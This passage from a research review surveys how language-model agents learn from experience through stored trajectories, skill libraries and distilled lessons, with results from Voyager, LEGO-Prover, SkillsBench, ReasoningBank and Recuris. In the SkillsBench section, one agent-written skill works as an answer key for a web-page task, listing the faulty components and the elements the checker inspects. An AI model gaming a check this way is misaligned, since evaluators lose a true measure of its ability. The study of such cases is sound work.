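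Later work by some of the same researchers provides indirect evidence. In *Inference-Time Distillation*, Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues (2025) collect an archive once and then freeze it. They mainly wanted to save money by letting a cheap model learn from an expensive one's examples, but in an appendix they also give the expensive model its own examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 89% of 134 ALFWorld test tasks without examples and 94% with examples from its own 500 practice tasks. So a 2025 model seems to benefit from its past work without any feedback during collection, though the difference is only about seven tasks and could partly be chance.

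The cheap model, GPT-4.1-mini, solved 18% of the tasks on its own, 84% with an archive of 100 of Claude's trajectories, and 87% with 500. As with Traj-Bootstrap, the gains came quickly and then levelled off, but here the archive had no effect on which trajectories were collected. The shape of Traj-Bootstrap's learning curve is therefore not evidence of a loop.

The 18% also suggests that the human-written starting examples may matter a lot, since GPT-4o-mini, an older model, began at 73% with a few of them. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but seeing valid commands and sensible plans probably accounts for much of the gap. Traj-Bootstrap can in principle start from an empty archive, and a loop would help more there. An agent that solves 18 of its first 100 tasks collects few successes in a single pass, but if those quickly make it better, it will collect many more from the next 100.

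### Training on the same archive

Sarukkai and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the successful trajectories it had collected with both curation methods. This was supervised training, without the trial and error of reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model beat the version with examples in its prompt on two of the three benchmarks and lost on the third. They describe the accuracy of the two as similar.

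So an archive collected for use in prompts can also serve as training data, as Lu and colleagues had hoped, and neither use is clearly better. But the fine-tuning took place after collection had finished, so it doesn't show whether the fine-tuned model would collect a better archive, which it would need to do for repeated rounds of collection and fine-tuning to keep improving the agent.

In *Inference-Time Distillation*, fine-tuning did better than putting examples in the prompt on ALFWorld, but much worse elsewhere. On ALFWorld, fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini scored 94%, while the same model using examples alone scored 87%. Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues compare the 94% with their full system's 96%, but that comparison is less fair because the full system hands a step over to Claude whenever GPT-4.1-mini's answers disagree.

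They repeated the experiment on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to carry out chores in simulated apps for email, music and calendars. The commercial fine-tuning services failed on their data. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model they could train themselves, appeared to learn normally but then solved none of the tasks. The same model solved 32% of the tasks with Claude's examples in its prompt, up from 11% without them. Fine-tuning might well have worked with more careful training, which putting examples in the prompt didn't require.

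*Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian, 2026) also finds that fine-tuning works better than examples in the prompt for synthetic decision problems. The training data came from a program that already had access to the best actions, so the result provides little evidence about agents that learn from their own attempts.

### What the examples leave out

The AppWorld results also show the limits of this kind of archive. With 147 of Claude's trajectories to draw on, GPT-4.1-mini solved 55% of the test tasks, compared with 28% alone, while Claude itself solved about 83%. Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues examined 53 tasks that Claude solved and GPT-4.1-mini failed. They asked another language model to trace each failure to the examples in the prompt, which it did in 48 cases. In 33 of those, it judged that the examples did not show something the agent needed,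 such as how to use a particular app function or handle an error. A language model's diagnosis is a rough guide, but this one fits the rest of their results.

In one of these tasks, the agent had to remove some songs from a Spotify queue. One of the three retrieved trajectories showed how to read the queue, but none showed how to delete from it. Claude solved the task by deleting from the back of the queue to the front, so that removing one song didn't change the positions of the others it still had to remove. The weaker model had no example of this and failed.

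An agent that learns only from its own successes is especially likely to have such gaps. If it never manages to delete a song from the queue, its archive will have no trajectory that does this. Alongside Traj-Bootstrap, Sarukkai and Zhang describe a system that writes code for machine-learning libraries. That system partly compensates by favouring solutions that were hard to find and removing near-duplicates, but it still has to find each solution once.

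Adding more text from the same trajectories doesn't fill the gaps either. In *Inference-Time Distillation*, putting whole trajectories in the prompt at the start of an ALFWorld task gave the same 87% success rate as retrieving short extracts at every step, but cost about a quarter more. Increasing the number of extracts from one to four raised success from 75% to 86%, and increasing it to ten added almost nothing.

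Much of a trajectory does not help with later tasks. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026), which uses a frozen bank of 623 successful trajectories, notes that these can include detours and failed attempts before the success. *More Memory, Worse Agents* examines the related risk that an agent reproduces errors through what it stores. Other researchers distil short lessons from trajectories instead of keeping the full record.

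*Learning What to Remember* (2026) varies what it stores by environment. For database questions, it stores a compact version of each solved task, with the question, the valid queries and the answer. For command-line tasks, complete trajectories transfer poorly because they are full of file paths, user names and process numbers specific to one machine, so it keeps only short patterns from commands that worked, such as how to change file permissions or edit many files at once.

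## Voyager, LEGO-Prover and SkillsBench: skills that agents write for themselves

A stored trajectory shows what an agent did once, and the model still has to work out which parts apply to a new task. Some agents do this work in advance by writing and storing a general procedure, either as code or as instructions. Code has the further advantage that a new program can call an old one in a single line, so an agent can in principle build complicated skills out of simple ones. Researchers call this *library learning*, after the libraries of functions that programmers share.

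As with any archive, a growing library doesn't show that the agent uses what it stores.

### How Voyager writes a skill

Voyager is an agent that plays Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and turn them into tools. Better tools let them gather better materials, from wood to stone, then iron, then diamond. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gave a frozen GPT-4 the single goal of discovering as many different things as possible.

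The agent doesn't see the screen. It receives a text description of its surroundings and belongings, and it acts by writing short JavaScript programs from basic commands such as mining a block or crafting an item. A skill is one of these programs, and it enters the library as follows:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the agent's current situation, such as crafting a stone shovel.
2. A cheaper model, GPT-3.5, writes some general advice on the task. The system uses this advice and the latest feedback from the game to search the library by embedding, and retrieves the five most relevant skills.
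3. GPT-4 writes a program with those five skills in its prompt. The prompt also tells it to make the program general enough for later programs to build on.
4. The system runs the program and returns any problems to GPT-4. The game may report that the agent needs two more planks, or the code may fail because it asks for an "acacia axe", which doesn't exist in Minecraft.
5. A second copy of GPT-4 judges from the agent's belongings and surroundings whether it has completed the task. If not, it suggests a correction and GPT-4 tries again. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moves on to another task.
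6. If the program passes, GPT-3.5 writes a description of it, and the system stores the program under the embedding of that description.

A language model does the check in the fifth step, so the check is a judge and not a verifier. It sometimes makes mistakes, such as not accepting spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider. But when Wang and colleagues removed it, the agent discovered 73% fewer items. The check also determines whether the agent retries a task or moves on, so this drop doesn't show how much the check improved the library itself.

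### What the library added

Voyager discovered 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison. The skill library explains only part of this lead, because those agents also lacked Voyager's way of choosing tasks. With randomly chosen tasks, Voyager discovered 93% fewer items.

Without the library, Voyager took about as long as the full system to make its first wooden tool (7 rounds, compared with 6) and its first stone tool (9, compared with 11), but longer to make its first iron tool (29, compared with 21). The full system made a diamond tool in one of three runs, and the version without a library never did. That version's discoveries also levelled off in the later part of the run. The library seems to have mattered more as the tasks became harder, which makes sense if difficult programs build on earlier ones, though three runs per version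 is very few.

Wang and colleagues then cleared the agent's inventory, put it in a new world, and gave it four tasks it had not attempted before. Each agent had three attempts per task, with a limit of 50 rounds per attempt. The table shows the average number of rounds in the successful attempts. AutoGPT, another agent from 2023, splits a large goal into smaller ones.

| Version | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
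|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager with its library | 19 | 18 | 21 | 18 |
| Voyager without its library | 36 (2 of 3 succeeded) | 30 | 27 | 26 |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1 of 3) | 30 (1 of 3) | None succeeded | 30 (2 of 3) |
| AutoGPT alone | None succeeded | None succeeded | None succeeded | None succeeded |

This test had both held-out tasks and a reset baseline, which was unusual for its time. The tasks were related to the earlier ones because the new world had different terrain but the same rules and recipes. Voyager succeeded in 11 of the 12 attempts even without its library, so the library mainly made it faster, saving about 11 rounds per task on average. If building the library took all 160 rounds of the main experiment, it would take about 15 tasks like these to save that many rounds.

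AutoGPT's improvement shows that one agent can use skills written by another, although AutoGPT with the library still did worse than Voyager without it.

Wang and colleagues write that the skills compound the agent's abilities "rapidly". The widening gap between the two versions is consistent with that, but the experiments counted items and rounds and did not measure how often new programs called old ones. The retrieved programs may have helped mainly as examples of valid code, much as old trajectories help Traj-Bootstrap. Telling these explanations apart would require examining the code in the solutions.

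### Counting how often agents reuse a skill

*Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) did this for two mathematical systems, LEGO-Prover and TroVE. Their developers had designed both systems to learn reusable libraries and had reported that they solved more problems than earlier methods.

LEGO-Prover translates proofs from ordinary English into a formal language that the proof-checking program Isabelle can verify. Its prover attempts the problems and suggests *lemmas*, small intermediate results that might help. Its evolver tries to prove these lemmas and adapts older ones to make them more useful. Both parts share a library of lemmas. TroVE answers mathematics questions by writing Python programs, and it stores helper functions that might be useful again.

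Berlot-Attwell and colleagues searched each LEGO-Prover solution for the exact text of every lemma in the prover's prompt. A lemma counted as reused once if it appeared in the solutions to two problems, and twice if it appeared in three. Because the prover might have changed the spacing or added a comment, they also searched for each lemma's name alone.

LEGO-Prover created more than 20,000 lemmas. Only 1,233 of them, about 6%, appeared in the prompts for the attempts that solved a problem. One lemma appeared word for word in the solutions to two problems, and none appeared in three. The looser search by name found six lemmas that the prover had reused once.

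TroVE's records weren't public, so the researchers ran it again on 3,201 test questions. It finished with 15 functions of its own, but correct solutions reused only two of them. They reused a function that tests whether a number is a perfect square once, and one that tests whether a number is prime twice.

But exact copying is a strict test. The LEGO-Prover paper had said that many lemmas help as reference examples even when the prover can't use them directly. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) therefore measured how much of a lemma appears in the prover's solution in the same order. If 15 words of a 20-word lemma appear in order in the solution, the prover has kept 75% of it.

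Researchers compared the lemmas retrieved for the prover's prompts with lemmas that LEGO-Prover had written but not retrieved. The retrieved lemmas were more similar to the solutions, so the prover was drawing on them. When they counted only lemmas that were similar to the solutions of at least two problems, the retrieved lemmas no longer had a significant lead over the others.

Using a stored skill is different from reusing it. With GPT-4o-mini, LEGO-Prover copied a lemma word for word in 13 of its 189 solutions and used the name of one in 47, but it never copied the same lemma into solutions to two different problems. The prover requests a lemma for one problem, the evolver supplies it, and the prover uses it there. This is local correction in the first section's terms, even though the lemma passes through a library.

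Isabelle had checked the lemmas, so errors in the library didn't limit reuse. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues think the lemmas were too specific to help with other problems. Retrieval also limited reuse, because for some problems the search returned only lemmas that it returned for no other problem.

The problems may also have had little in common. After looking through TroVE's questions, the researchers tentatively concluded that the questions are too varied for this kind of learning, and that standard Python libraries already cover what they share. Minecraft is much better suited to building a skill library, because a player repeatedly needs many of the same materials and tools.

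### What produced the gains instead

If LEGO-Prover rarely reuses its lemmas, something else must explain its results. In the 2024 study, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gave each problem its own library, so nothing could pass between problems. On a sample of 12 problems, this version solved only one fewer than the original. They suggest that LEGO-Prover benefits mostly from self-correction, because the evolver keeps returning to steps that the prover failed to prove. The test alone is weak evidence, since a shared library has few chances to help across 12 problems.

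Their experiment with TroVE is more informative. For each question, TroVE writes 15 programs and chooses the most common answer. Five of the programs ignore the library, five create a new function, and five use functions from the library. The researchers replaced the last group with more programs of the other two kinds, so that TroVE still had 15 attempts but could no longer reuse anything. Its accuracy then rose on three of the four subjects they tested, significantly on two. In number theory, it rose from 25.8% to 29.0%. TroVE's benefit therefore seems to come from voting over many attempts, and using the library usually made it worse.

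The 2025 study adds a comparison at equal compute. Its baseline, Draft-Sketch-Prove, has the model translate the whole proof and try again if Isabelle rejects the result. With GPT-4o and the same number of attempts, LEGO-Prover appeared better, but each of its attempts used about six times as much compute because the evolver runs alongside the prover. With o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, each attempt used about 14 times as much.

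The table shows the percentage of problems solved, first with the same number of attempts for both systems, then with LEGO-Prover limited to the baseline's budget. Results for the more expensive models come from samples of the test problems.

| Model and share of test problems | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same attempts | LEGO-Prover, same budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
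| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o, 10% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 22.2% |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

At the same budget, LEGO-Prover's advantage over Draft-Sketch-Prove disappears. A library may need time to become useful, however, so a smaller budget could cut LEGO-Prover off too early. To test this, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues extended the Draft-Sketch-Prove runs to roughly LEGO-Prover's full budget. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Draft-Sketch-Prove stayed level or ahead throughout. They could not afford the same test with o3-mini.

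They knew of no other study of library learning with language models that had controlled for compute. They also suspected that extra compute explained the success of DynaSaur, an agent that had the best reported results on a benchmark of general tasks but rarely reused its stored functions.

These studies used models from 2023 to early 2025. A stronger model might write more general skills or recognise more reliably when an old one applies.

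### SkillsBench: skills written before the agent solves the task

Many agents now use the standard skill format that Anthropic introduced in 2025. A skill is a folder containing written instructions and sometimes scripts or reference files. The agent first sees a short description of each skill and opens the full instructions if the skill looks useful. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about 2 million skills in public and commercial collections and built a benchmark to measure how much skills help.

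SkillsBench has 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. A program, rather than a language model, checks each result. Li and colleagues compared agents without skills to the same agents with *curated* skills, which people had written or selected for that kind of task. Across 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, curated skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

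In one task, agents use river-flow data to identify places at risk of flooding. Without a skill, agents improvised statistical methods and succeeded 1.9% of the time. The curated skill names the probability distribution that the US Geological Survey uses and explains how to fit it. Agents with this skill succeeded 68.5% of the time.

For three combinations, the researchers added a third condition, in which the agent writes its own skills:

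| Software and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Curated skills raised scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points, while self-written skills lowered them by 8.1 to 11.5. The first version of SkillsBench, from earlier in 2026, reported a smaller loss of 1.3 points from self-written skills. The size of the loss therefore seems to depend on the set-up, but neither version found a benefit from them.

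How the agents wrote the skills affects what we can conclude from these results about learning from experience. SkillsBench uses two sessions. In the first, an agent receives the task instructions, access to the files, and a guide to writing skills. SkillsBench prompts it to write skills for this type of task and adds "Do not solve the task directly". In the second, a fresh agent attempts the task with those skills.

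The first agent writes the skill without a scored attempt to learn from or feedback from the program that checks results. It can use only what the model already knows and what it can see in the files. The second agent then attempts the same task that the first one read about, so nothing is carried from one task to another. The result therefore measures how well an agent can write instructions in advance, not whether reusing discovered solutions helps.

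The choice of tasks also makes it especially hard for a model to write useful skills in advance. Li and colleagues rejected tasks if skills made no measurable difference to the results. This favours tasks that require knowledge the model lacks and therefore can't write down. It also means the large benefit from curated skills may not carry over to ordinary work.

### Why self-written skills lowered the score

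To find the causes, Li and colleagues examined a small number of runs in detail, most of them with unusually large differences between conditions.

In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the self-written skills. Agents usually found the curated skills, which the software presented to them in its normal way.

With Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes left too little of the run for the task, because both sessions shared a single run. In one case, the first agent had to write a skill for converting a 3D model to another file format. It converted the model correctly while working on the skill, but saved the result in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. The run ended before the agent finished writing the skill.

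When agents did use a self-written skill, they sometimes followed its mistakes. For a task about measuring a scanned object, the skill stated confidently that the measurements were in millimetres. Two runs applied its conversion without question, and their answers for the object's mass were wrong by a factor of a thousand. The curated skill warned against exactly this assumption. (The researchers later changed the checking program to accept the millimetre interpretation too, so this example is less clear than it first appears.)

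These causes don't fully explain the losses. If agents usually ignored their skills, their scores should have stayed close to those without skills, because an unopened skill can't mislead an agent. Codex and Gemini CLI had the largest losses, yet they wrote their skills in a separate process beforehand, so writing them could not have taken time away from the task. Missing results can't account for the losses either, since Gemini's score would have risen by only about 3 points even if all 8 of its missing runs had succeeded.

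Misleading skills may therefore have been more common than the small audit suggests, or some other difference between the conditions may have lowered the scores.

The self-written skill that succeeded most clearly was effectively an answer key for one task, which was to fix a web page. The first agent found the faulty components and listed them in the skill, along with the page elements that the checking program would inspect. The second agent then succeeded every time, while agents with the curated skill always failed.

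Curated skills can also do harm, and they lowered the average success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. Some of them led agents into a complicated method when a simple one would have worked. Long instructions were less useful too. The longest skills added only 0.7 points on average, although just five tasks had skills of that length, while short and medium-length ones added about 20. So an agent that keeps adding advice to its skills could make them worse even if all the advice is correct. (Skills can also go out of date, which a later section discusses.)

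### Skills written after the agent solves the task

*MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 75 of the SkillsBench tasks but had the agents write their skills from experience. Each agent first attempted the tasks without skills. When an agent solved a task, it turned the trajectory into a skill and attempted the same task five more times with that skill. All the agents ran on GPT-5.5, including Claude Code, which normally uses Anthropic's models.

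This time self-written skills helped. The researchers' own agent, MUSE-Autoskill, improved from 46.95% to 53.42%. Codex gained 2.72 points and Claude Code 1.84. So the SkillsBench result does not mean agents can't write useful skills. An agent that has solved a task can record details it could not have known beforehand, such as the exact file format the checking program expects.

But the test replays the same task, which is the weakest form of new task described in the first section. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this may exaggerate the benefit. They checked the skills from MUSE-Autoskill and found no stored answers, but some of the skills contained file names or numerical ranges from the original run.

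MUSE-Autoskill wrote skills for 47 of the 75 tasks. On those tasks, its success rate was 74.9% without skills, 81.2% with human-written skills and 85.2% with its own. It wrote no skills for the other 28 tasks, which the researchers counted as failures. The averages imply that the agent also scored zero on those 28 tasks when it worked without skills, so counting them as failures did not lower its score. With human-written skills, the averages imply a success rate of about 24% on the same tasks.

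So the agent's own skills made it more reliable at tasks it could already solve sometimes. Human-written skills also helped it solve tasks where it had never succeeded. The agent's own skills can't do this directly, because it has no success on those tasks to record. Traj-Bootstrap's archive has gaps for the same reason.

Even a successful run can produce a bad skill. In one task, an agent controlling a simulated heating system saved a method of calibrating the controller that had worked once. The simulation's random noise differed in later runs, and the saved method often produced unsuitable settings. The agent's success rate fell from 80% to 20%.

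Lin and colleagues also gave the skills to Hermes, an agent that had not created them. Skills from MUSE-Autoskill raised its score from 37.2% to 51.9%, while human-written skills raised it to 48.0%. Skills from Codex made almost no difference. The MUSE-Autoskill result confirms that a good skill can help another agent, as with Voyager's library. But Hermes was attempting the same tasks the skills came from, so the result doesn't show that skills transfer between tasks.

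The second benchmark, SkillLearnBench, groups 100 problems into 20 types. MUSE-Autoskill solved 43 without skills, 48 with its own, and 72 with human-written ones. The agent attempted each problem only once per condition, so the gain of five from its own skills could easily be chance. The gain of 29 from human-written skills is less likely to be chance.

Skills can also save tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. MUSE-Autoskill used a median of about 364,000 tokens to write a skill. Each run with its own skill then used about 80,000 fewer tokens than a run without one, so it takes about five uses to make up for the tokens spent writing the skill. Five uses is few for a routine task, but the lemmas in LEGO-Prover's library were never reused nearly that often.

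### Training a model to write better skills

The agents above are instructed to write general skills, but they aren't rewarded when those skills prove useful. *SkillOS* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adds that reward, using two models. The *executor* solves tasks using skills from a library, and its weights stay fixed. After each task, the *curator* reads the trajectory and a judgement of whether the executor succeeded, then adds, rewrites or deletes skills. The curator is trained with reinforcement learning.

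The curator trains on groups of related tasks, and each group begins with an empty library. If a group contains n tasks, the main part of the reward is:

r = (s₂ + s₃ + … + sₙ) / (n − 1)

Here, sᵢ is 1 if the executor solves task i and 0 if it fails. The first task doesn't count because the library is still empty when the executor attempts it. If a group has five tasks and the executor solves the second, fourth and fifth, the main reward is 3/4. Smaller additional rewards encourage the curator to make valid changes, write good instructions and keep the library short. A correct skill that never helps with a later task doesn't increase the main reward.

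Ouyang and colleagues tested the system on ALFWorld, the simulated household from the previous section. The executor was Qwen3-8B, a small open model:

| Who writes the skills | Success rate on 140 test tasks |
|---|---|
| No library | 47.9% |
| Qwen3-8B without curator training | 53.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro without curator training | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-8B with curator training | 61.2% |

Skills from experience helped a little even when the curator was untrained. Training the curator added about 8 points more, and the trained curator outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more capable model in general. Results varied by a few points between runs, so the small gap between the two untrained curators may be noise. But the trained curator's success suggests that writing reusable skills is a separate ability, which a model can learn from feedback on whether its skills help later.

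This experiment tests transfer to new tasks more directly than SkillsBench or MUSE-Autoskill does, because the test tasks are separate from the training tasks and skills from earlier tasks have to help with later ones. But as in Traj-Bootstrap, all the tasks belong to the same few types of household chore.

The comparison between the untrained and trained Qwen3-8B also resembles the swap test from the first section, and it suggests that training improved how the system learns from experience. But this is a single improvement, and it came from reinforcement learning on groups of tasks that the researchers prepared. Each group started with an empty library, so training never tested whether a curator learns faster when it inherits a large library.

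## ReasoningBank and its successors: lessons carried to other tasks

A skill is a whole procedure and can run to several pages. Some agents instead store lessons of a few sentences, such as a warning to look past the first page of search results. A lesson leaves out most of what happened in the attempt, so it may fit tasks where the original trajectory or program would be useless. Lessons can also come from failed attempts, which Traj-Bootstrap discards.

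Some of the SkillOS researchers had earlier built ReasoningBank, a system of this kind. It is the starting point or a comparison in most of the later studies below.

### How an attempt becomes a lesson

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, describe an agent with a frozen model that receives tasks one at a time and never sees the correct answers. Its archive starts empty. Suppose the agent works on a shopping website and has to find out when a customer placed their first order. The cycle might go like this:

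1. The agent opens the customer's account, reads the page of recent orders, and reports the oldest order on that page.
2. A language model reads the task and the trajectory and judges whether the agent succeeded. It notices that the agent never opened the older pages, so it labels the attempt a failure.
3. A language model then extracts lessons from the trajectory. It looks for strategies that worked in a success and for pitfalls in a failure. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. This one might be titled "Check the full order history" and advise the agent to look for more pages before treating a list as complete.
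4. The system adds the lessons to the archive. It doesn't merge them with older ones or delete anything.
5. Later, the agent has to add up everything a customer spent in a year. The system uses embeddings to find similar past tasks and puts their lessons into the prompt.

Ouyang and colleagues follow one lesson, "User-Specific Information Navigation", through a run. The first version only covers finding the right navigation links. Later versions add a reminder to recheck identifiers, then advice to use the site's search and filters so that nothing is missed. The last version is an instruction to compare the findings with the task's requirements and reconsider the options. This single hand-picked case shows that a lesson can become much more general than the actions it came from.

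### What the lessons added

The main test used WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on several websites, including a shop, its administration pages and a discussion forum. Ouyang and colleagues compared an agent using ReasoningBank with the same agent without memory and with two other kinds of archive. *Synapse* reuses past trajectories, and *Agent Workflow Memory* extracts routines from successful ones.

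| Archive | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 46.7% | 41.7% |
| Trajectories (Synapse) | 42.1% | 47.7% | 42.6% |
| Routines (Agent Workflow Memory) | 44.1% | 47.6% | 40.8% |
| Lessons (ReasoningBank) | 48.8% | 53.9% | 46.3% |

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent also needed fewer steps per task, 8.3 instead of 9.7. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix reported problems in real software projects, lessons raised the success rate from 34.2% to 38.8% with Flash and from 54.0% to 57.4% with Pro.

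The agent attempts each task once, so these gains don't come from retrying. But many of the tasks take place on the same few websites, so most of the evidence is at the middle level of novelty described in the first section.

Ouyang and colleagues also claim that the lessons generalise to more distant tasks. Part of their evidence comes from a subset of WebArena in which each task involves several websites. ReasoningBank beat the strongest alternative there by 4.6 points on average, but the subset is small. Scores move in steps of about 3.4 points, which implies 29 tasks, so the average gain amounts to one extra task solved with each of two models and two extra tasks with the third.

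Mind2Web, another set of web tasks, includes a test on unfamiliar domains. On that test, the lessons raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of correct steps from 31.9% to 36.6%, but the share of tasks with every step correct rose only from 1.0% to 1.6%.

Lessons from failures seem to help, but they account for less of the gain than lessons from successes. On WebArena's shopping tasks, Flash scored 39.0% without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only, and 49.7% with lessons from failures as well. Agent Workflow Memory fell from 44.4% to 42.2% when it was also given failed attempts, because a routine copied from a failure repeats the mistake, while a lesson can explain how to avoid it.

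The judge was right only 72.7% of the time on these tasks. The success rate hardly changed when the researchers simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%. That is reassuring, but the simulated judges made mistakes at random. A real judge may repeat the same mistake, such as accepting every confident answer, and could fill the archive with lessons that share that error.

Ouyang and colleagues then let the agent make five attempts at each task and draw its lessons from comparing all five. On the shopping tasks, the success rate of a randomly chosen attempt rose from 49.7% to 53.0%. Extra attempts also helped more when the agent had memory. Picking the best of five raised the score from 39.0% to 42.2% without memory, and from 49.7% to 55.1% with it. They describe this as a positive feedback loop between memory and extra computation. The results are evidence that each can help the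 other, but the experiment doesn't test whether the gains grow over successive rounds.

### Sixteen failures and eighty-six new tasks

ReasoningBank adds lessons after every task without testing whether they help. Yu, Wu and colleagues test each change before accepting it and hold out a large set of tasks for the final evaluation (*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, 2026).

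Their system, Recuris, works on τ²-Bench, where an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. The agent must follow the company's policies and use tools to change a database. In a typical retail task, a customer wants to return two skateboards and a smart watch and exchange an e-reader for a model with more storage. The agent discusses the details, the customer confirms, and the agent promises to take care of it, but the conversation ends without any change to the database. Without Recuris, the agent made no change in 42% of the attempts that required one.

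The Recuris archive has four parts:

- written skills
- a format for a running list of the customer's requests, each marked pending, done or blocked
- rules for when a skill enters the prompt
- checks that mark a request as done only when a tool has confirmed it

A separate agent reads the records of failed attempts, decides which of these parts to repair, and writes a change. The system accepts the change only if it fixes the original failure and passes a test on other tasks. The weights and the agent that writes the changes stay fixed.

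Yu and colleagues divided the 114 retail tasks before they began. The system learned from failures on 16 tasks and used 12 to test its changes. The other 86 played no part until the final evaluation, in which the agent attempted each one four times. The researchers ran the whole process three times:

| Run and stage | Success on the 86 unseen tasks | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting archive | 54.1% | |
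| Run A: rounds 1, 2 and 3 | 63.1%, 66.0%, 66.0% | 9.0, 11.9, 11.9 |
| Run B: rounds 1, 2 and 4 | 64.5%, 64.8%, 57.9% | 10.5, 10.8, 3.8 |
| Run C: first, second and final archive | 64.5%, 71.5%, 63.4% | 10.5, 17.4, 9.3 |

Eight of the nine archives raised success by 9 to 17 points. The other, from the fourth round of run B, never reached the prompt because of a fault, so it serves as an accidental control. Runs A and B used different software for the agent that writes the changes but arrived at similar repairs.

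This is much stronger evidence of transfer than a rising score on a stream of tasks, because no unseen task influenced the archive. But the 17-point gain is the best of nine results on the same test, so chance probably inflated it. A gain of about 10 points is more typical.

In run C, the second archive gained another 7 points over the first, which Yu and colleagues cite as evidence that "iteration compounds." The final archive in that run lost this gain and ended about a point below the first, and run A stopped improving after its second round. The test for accepting changes may be too weak to prevent such losses, because two runs of an identical archive could differ by about 12 points in either direction on development sets of 10 to 14 tasks.

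### What the agent had learned

In this system, most of the benefit came from the running list of requests, and the written skills added little. Yu and colleagues took a finished archive and removed parts of it. This test used all 114 retail tasks, including the 28 that had helped to build the archive:

| Parts in use | Success |
|---|---|
| Neither | 58.1% |
| Skills only | 60.1% |
| List of requests only | 82.0% |
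| Both, with each skill supplied when relevant | 83.6% |
| All skills in the prompt on every turn, with the model deciding when to use them | 65.6% |

The list alone gained 24 points. Adding skills to it gained 1.5 more, well within the uncertainty. Putting every skill in the prompt and letting the model choose did far worse than the list alone.

Experience still mattered. The archive in its starting form, before any learning from failures, made no measurable difference. The 16 practice tasks mainly gave the agent a better way to track unfinished work, including a record of whether the customer had authorised each request. Such a record can help with customers and products the agent has never dealt with.

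The archive also helped models that were not used to build it. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 87.9% of its attempts at the 114 retail tasks with the archive, up from 72.4% without it. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 76.1%, up from 58.3%.

### Why the airline tasks showed no clear gain

τ²-Bench also has 50 airline tasks, and Yu and colleagues built archives for these in the same way. They tested two of them on 25 and 29 unseen tasks and found no clear gain from either. The agent had already solved 73% and 81% of these tasks without help. The archives also came into use less often, on 15 of the 25 tasks and 13 of the 29, whereas most of the retail archives came into use on nearly every task.

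Yu and colleagues conclude that a memory transfers only to new tasks that still contain the kind of failure it repairs. A memory that stops an agent from forgetting a promised refund can't help with tasks where the agent already processes every refund. They say that nearly all the airline failures worth repairing had gone into the practice and development sets, which left little to fix in the test set.

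The condition is sensible, but they formulated it after seeing the result. A test of 25 or 29 tasks could also miss a gain of several points. A more convincing check would be to sort the failures in a new set of tasks by type, predict from this how much an archive should help, and only then test the archive.

Some of their other results support the condition. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 started with similar scores on the retail tasks (73.5% and 72.4%), but the same archive added 4.8 percentage points for Gemini and 15.6 for Claude. Room for improvement alone can't explain that difference. The two models may fail for different reasons, only some of which the archive addresses.

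The tasks must also have enough in common for a repair to carry over. On Terminal-Bench, a collection of unrelated command-line jobs, the system tried to build an archive across tasks in thirteen runs, but no change passed its test.

### Lessons from other kinds of programming

Retail tasks all involve the same shop, but in *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether experience helps with a different kind of work. They used six programming benchmarks, ranging from short competition problems to machine-learning research. For each benchmark, the agent could use only memories from other benchmarks.

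They stored the same attempts in four forms. A *trajectory* keeps the commands and their results, and a *workflow* keeps only the useful commands. A *summary* describes what happened and why, while an *insight* is a general lesson in ReasoningBank's format that leaves out file names and other details. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-5-mini solved in at least one of three attempts:

| Benchmark | No memory | Trajectories | Workflows | Summaries | Insights |
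|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 91.0% | 94.0% | 92.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Aider Polyglot | 47.0% | 49.0% | 47.0% | 46.0% | 47.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.0% | 77.0% | 77.0% | 76.0% | 77.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 31.5% | 27.0% | 34.8% | 37.1% | 36.0% |
| ReplicationBench | 11.1% | 12.2% | 11.1% | 13.3% | 18.9% |
| MLGym-Bench | 66.7% | 58.3% | 58.3% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| All tasks | 52.3% | 53.4% | 53.8% | 54.6% | 56.0% |

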